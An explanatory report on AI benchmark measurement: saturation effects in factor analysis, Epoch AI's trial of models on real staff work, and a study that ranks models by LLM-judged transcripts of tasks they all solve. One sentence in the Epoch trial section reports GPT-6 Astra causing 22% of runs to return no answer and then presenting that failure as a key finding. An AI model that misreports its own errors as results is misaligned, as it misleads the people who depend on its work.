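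The prediction test is easier than forecasting scores on an entirely new kind of task. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, whereas a forecaster facing a new kind of task has no similar benchmarks to use. Zhu did not try hiding all four at once.

Other researchers have found very different numbers of factors. Zhu cites studies that found one general factor in 591 models, three in 29 models and eight in 60. Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding when to stop counting factors. The *ADELE technical blog* also attributes it to the choice of tests, since a collection that isn't diverse enough cannot reveal all the abilities models have.

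### How saturation changes the number of dimensions

Saturation can create a dimension that doesn't exist. Take three models that differ in only one ability, and two tests with a slope of 1 and no noise:

| Model's capability | Easy test, difficulty 0 | Hard test, difficulty 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 50% |

Nearly all the gain from the weak model to the middle one is on the easy test, while nearly all the gain from the middle model to the strong one is on the hard test. The scores therefore lie on a bent line. A single principal component can describe only a straight line, so principal component analysis assigns 18% of the variance to a second component. This component reflects only the ceiling of one test and the floor of the other, but an analyst might call it "advanced reasoning". Converting the scores to logits straightens the line and removes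 the second component.

This could explain why, in Zhu's study, using three factors helped linear prediction methods but hurt tree-based ones. Tree-based methods split the data at thresholds, so they can follow a curve with a single input. Linear methods can't, so the extra factors may partly compensate for the curve they miss. Zhu rescaled the scores, which doesn't remove the curve, and left saturation outside the study's scope. Another possible explanation is the small sample, since 96 configurations are few for tree-based methods, and the linear methods had lower errors overall.

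Noise near the ceiling can make two tests look only weakly related even when they measure the same ability. Suppose two 200-question tests measure the same ability, with a slope of 1, and the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 0.5. Sampling noise alone limits the correlation between the tests to about 0.93 if the models average 50%, and to about 0.33 if they average 99%. This random scatter weakens the first component but doesn't create a consistent second one, so parallel analysis should usually filter it out.

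Saturation can also hide real differences between models. If every strong model scores 98% on the available vision tests, an analysis will find no separate vision skill among them, even if their scores would differ widely on harder tests. The four-axis index has a related problem on its axis for older question-answering tests. The eight benchmarks that define this axis most purely had no scores from models newer than mid-2024, and most of the older models already scored around 90%. The apparent human lead on this axis is therefore only over older models.

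Running some old tests on new models would fill that gap, but would not reveal differences above the tests' ceiling. To learn whether two skills are still distinct at the frontier, testers need an unsaturated benchmark for each skill and enough strong models tested on both.

### A trial with real work

Epoch AI also graded the leading models' work by the standards it applies to its own staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). According to Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research project design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, had its own workspace and Google account, and made one attempt per task without human help.

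In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the grading criteria met on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November results met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the ECI.

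This is consistent with the ECI's ranking. The index compares models with one another and doesn't mark the level of a competent employee, so the highest-ranked model can still be below that level. The October results agree fairly well with the index, since both leaders of the trial were also at or near the top of the ECI that month. However, the trial shows that a record ECI doesn't mean a model can take over a job.

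The failures are also compatible with a single ability. A task with many requirements is hard to complete in full, even for a model that meets most of them. If a task had ten independent criteria and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 90% it would succeed about 35% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Real criteria are neither independent nor equally hard, but steady progress could still leave a model failing almost every task for a long time and then completing many of them in a short period.

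The kinds of mistakes the models made are better evidence of a missing dimension. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but worse when they had to interpret results or learn a style from examples, much as METR found with tasks that require judgment. Most benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to grade, so an index built from them may largely miss this skill. But open-ended tasks could also just be harder. To distinguish the two explanations, testers would need models with similar ECI scores that differ consistently in judgment, and 11 tasks with one attempt each are too few to show a consistent difference.

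Epoch AI has already removed a simple chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch AI keeps dropping the tasks that models master, as Artificial Analysis did with the solved questions in CritPt, average scores could stay near 65% while the share of work that models can do keeps growing.

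## October 2026: ranking models by how they solve tasks they all pass

Two models can reach the same right answer in very different ways. Benchmark scores don't reflect this difference, which appears in the transcripts of the models' reasoning, messages and use of tools. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, Hamada, Yeon and colleagues tested whether transcripts of correctly solved tasks reveal ability when scores no longer do. If so, evaluators could keep using old benchmarks when they can't build harder ones fast enough.

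Educational testers had already tried something similar with people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate Assessment via Process Data*, used logs of the actions that adults took in a computer-based problem-solving test. The logs made the ability estimates much more precise, and one task with its log could be as informative as three tasks scored only on the result. But their method identifies which behaviours matter by relating people's actions on some tasks to their success on others, so it doesn't work if everyone succeeds at everything. Hamada and colleagues therefore calibrated their methods on earlier models whose ability they had measured on harder questions.

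### Simulating saturation

Nobody can check predictions of ability against a truly saturated benchmark, so Hamada and colleagues recreated saturation with old data. They grouped models by half-year of release, except that all models from 2023 formed a single group. Most groups had eight models. The questions came from existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, including GPQA Diamond and HLE.

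The researchers used each group of models as a reference for predicting the ability of the next group. They called a question saturated if the three strongest earlier models all answered it correctly, and used item response theory (IRT) to measure every model's ability on the remaining questions. The prediction methods used only transcripts that ended in a right answer to a saturated question, with up to 100 such questions per field.

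Hamada and colleagues compared four methods, which they call protocols:

- Pairwise judging shows a language model two correct transcripts for the same task and asks which came from the more capable model.
- Absolute scoring shows the judge one transcript and asks for a capability rating from 1 to 10.
- Deterministic features are simple counts, such as the length of the transcript, the number of tool calls and the rate of hedging words.
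- Embeddings turn each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content.

The last three methods convert their output into ability using a regression fitted to the earlier models. The baseline ignores the transcripts and gives every new model the average ability of the earlier ones.

Pairwise judging needs a different conversion. If the judge prefers a new model to an earlier one in w of n comparisons, its log odds of winning are roughly

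ℓ = log((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

Comparisons between pairs of earlier models show how much ℓ rises for each unit of ability. If it rises by k, the new model's estimated ability is the earlier model's plus ℓ/k. For example, 150 wins in 200 comparisons give an ℓ of 1.09, which puts the new model 1.4 units ahead if k is 0.8. The final estimate is a weighted average over all the earlier models and benchmarks, pulled towards the earlier models' average.

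This conversion also has a ceiling, so a new model that beats every earlier one nearly every time is hard to place. With the same k, 199 wins out of 200 put the new model 5.8 units ahead and 200 wins put it 6.6 ahead, so a single verdict changes the estimated lead by 0.8 units.

On one physics question from GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 and the much weaker gpt-oss-20b both gave the right answer. GLM-5.2 derived it in about 2,100 characters, while gpt-oss-20b mostly recalled it in about 700. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's transcript whichever came first and cited the derivation, but both transcripts got a 6 when rated separately. The judge missed a mistake in the derivation, so it had rewarded the presence of a proof rather than its correctness.

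### Results for 16 models

The main results cover the 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted abilities:

| Method | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Deterministic features | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
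| Absolute scoring | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had an error 5.3 times lower than the baseline's. In units of ability, its typical error was about 0.5, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. Hamada and colleagues also measured likelihood, which penalises a method for being confident and wrong. On average, pairwise judging gave the measured abilities about twice the likelihood the baseline did. It was the only method with a significant gain across the four fields, but within individual fields its gain was significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

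The 5.3-fold improvement is partly due to a few very large baseline errors. In a statistical model that limits their influence, pairwise judging reduced the error by a factor of 2.4, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. According to the study's overall ability estimates, which use all the questions, the average coding model improved by 1.2 units between early and late 2025. Assuming the same gain again would have predicted the early 2026 coding models with an error of 0.14, an eighth of the baseline's error on those estimates. Pairwise judging did better still, with an error one-fifteenth of the baseline's on the harder questions. But in science, the same trend forecast cut the baseline's error for early 2026 to about a quarter, while pairwise judging cut it by less than half. In mathematics, where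 progress slowed, both did worse than the baseline. The study did not test whether using transcripts improves on a trend line, which it must do to be useful.

### Reasoning, tools and stricter saturation

Hamada and colleagues removed parts of the transcripts to see where the information was. Pairwise judging depended most on the reasoning and the tool calls, and its predictions became notably worse without the reasoning. In coding, the information was spread fairly evenly along the transcript, and any third of the transcript was enough to beat the baseline, while in cybersecurity only the last third was enough.

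Tool use may also explain why the method works best in coding and cybersecurity, since the science and mathematics tasks involved no tools. An agent that repairs software leaves a long record of choices, while an answer to a science question may contain only a short argument. But the fields also differ in subject, and the study could not separate the effect of subject from the effect of tool use.

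The results also depend on what counts as saturated. The main definition only requires the three strongest earlier models to solve a question, so some of the new models may still fail it. Their scores would then still contain information, which the baseline ignores. A stricter test kept only the questions that every earlier and new model in the comparison had solved:

| Field | Error relative to baseline, main definition | Error relative to baseline, all models succeed |
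|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| All four | 0.19 | 0.49 |

On the stricter test, which is closer to a benchmark that all models pass, the overall improvement falls from fivefold to twofold, and the improvement in science disappears. Part of the drop comes from a change in the measure of true ability, which now includes the excluded questions. But the stricter test also removes questions on which weak models' correct solutions differ most visibly from strong models'.

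Transcripts have other uses when all the scores are high. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping a saturated benchmark and using it to study questions such as how reliable and efficient agents are and whether they succeed through shortcuts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's intentions often appear in its reasoning before it acts on them. These analyses can distinguish models with equal scores, but they don't place those models on the old capability scale.

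### When the judges were wrong

The science and mathematics data go back far enough to repeat the test on five groups of new models. Pairwise judging failed to improve on the baseline in four of the ten cases:

| New models | Science: baseline | Science: pairwise | Mathematics: baseline | Mathematics: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.65 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
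| Early 2025 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The two ties probably occurred where the judge could not tell the earlier models apart. The method drops a benchmark if the judge's preferences on it don't rise with ability, and a model without usable comparisons gets the baseline's prediction.

The largest failure came in early 2025, with the first reasoning models in the data. The judge for mathematics was Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model. Its error was 0.24 for the three new non-reasoning models but 6.20 for the five reasoning models, which it placed 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge roughly halved the error, although with so few models that difference could be chance. The deterministic features did much worse, with an error of 578. They include the length of the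 visible reasoning, and the regression could not have learned from the earlier models how to account for long reasoning.

Such a failure is especially harmful for anyone trying to detect a change in the rate of progress. The reasoning models steepened the trend on the joined scales, but a scale based on these transcripts would have hidden much of their gain in mathematics.

Pairwise judging's error did not grow with the size of a new model's lead over the strongest earlier model, while the other methods' errors did. This is encouraging for extrapolation, but the comparisons reached only one half-year ahead.

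Hamada and colleagues tested longer gaps in science by predicting the early 2026 models from progressively older references. The error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025 and 10.39 with those from 2023. It grew just as much when they predicted older models from newer ones, so it seems to depend on how different the models are rather than on whether the new ones are stronger. The method also did much worse without the strongest references than without the weakest, so evaluators would have to keep adding well-measured frontier models to the references.

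Coding transcripts predicted ability in cybersecurity with an error of 0.33, and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in coding with an error of 0.35, both far below the baseline. Transcripts from either field also predicted ability in science and mathematics about as well as those fields' own transcripts did. But science and mathematics transcripts did not predict ability in coding or cybersecurity significantly better than the baseline. This pattern fits a general ability that shows more clearly in long tasks, although a judge that only recognised newer models would produce some of the same pattern.

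### Hidden reasoning and the choice of judge

Outsiders can't read the full reasoning of most frontier models. Anthropic provides at most a summary, which a different model writes, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. OpenAI also offers optional summaries but not the raw text, according to its *Reasoning models*. Judges that read these summaries might partly be judging the model that wrote them.

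Hamada and colleagues therefore hid all reasoning and tested six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding. Pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six, and no other method was significantly better than the baseline. Tool calls can apparently replace some of the information lost by hiding the reasoning. But the test covered only coding, where the method works best, and a baseline set by the average earlier model is probably far too low for leading closed models. Science and mathematics would be a harder test, since hiding the reasoning there leaves only the written answer.

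METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning. Evaluators with such access could use the full method, but other researchers couldn't easily check their results.

The choice of judge can also greatly affect the precision of an estimate. Hamada and colleagues chose each judge from the three strongest earlier models, based on how well it placed the other earlier models. Switching to another of the three changed the error by a median of 0.30. That is larger than pairwise judging's average error of 0.26, though they consider it small because the median gap between pairwise judging and the baseline was 1.09.

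Judges can also share a preference for a style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the judges it tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. The physics example fits a preference for length. But length can't explain all of pairwise judging's success, because the deterministic features include length and did much worse. A developer that trained its models to be brief could still lower their estimated ability without making them less capable.

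More comparisons don't remove such a bias. Adding questions made the predictions worse for the mathematics models of early 2026. Averaging three judges usually helped little, though it cut the error for the early 2025 mathematics models from 3.97 to 2.75, below the baseline. Cost is less of an obstacle, since pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year of models.

### Order and distance

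Pairwise judging gives the distances between models as well as their order, because the sensitivity k converts wins into units of ability. Those units come from the earlier models, so the method extends the scale only if a given lead in ability produces the same share of wins among stronger models. If the judge is half as sensitive to differences between stronger models, the estimated distances will be half the true ones, though the ranking will still be correct.

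*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) shows that judges are most inconsistent on closely matched pairs, but that these errors do little harm to the overall ranking, which depends mainly on pairs that are far apart. This is reassuring for ranking many models of mixed ability, but less so at the frontier, where evaluators most want to compare models that are close together.

In coding, the eight late 2025 models varied widely. Giving them all their true average on the study's overall estimates would have produced an error of 0.62, while pairwise judging's error was 0.17, so the judges had clearly picked up differences within the group. The early 2026 models were much closer together, and giving them all their true average would have produced an error of about 0.11, the same as pairwise judging's. The judges had found roughly how far the group had advanced, but the error gives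 little evidence that they could tell its members apart.

The method also needs earlier models whose ability is known. At first, evaluators can use models they measured before the benchmarks saturated. If no harder tests arrive, they will eventually have to calibrate on models whose ability only the judges have estimated, and any error will carry over to the next group. If evaluators had done this in early 2025, they would have placed the reasoning models two to three units too low on the mathematics scale, and they would probably have placed the models compared with them too low as well. Hamada and colleagues did not test this kind of repeated calibration, because they measured each new group of reference models with harder questions.
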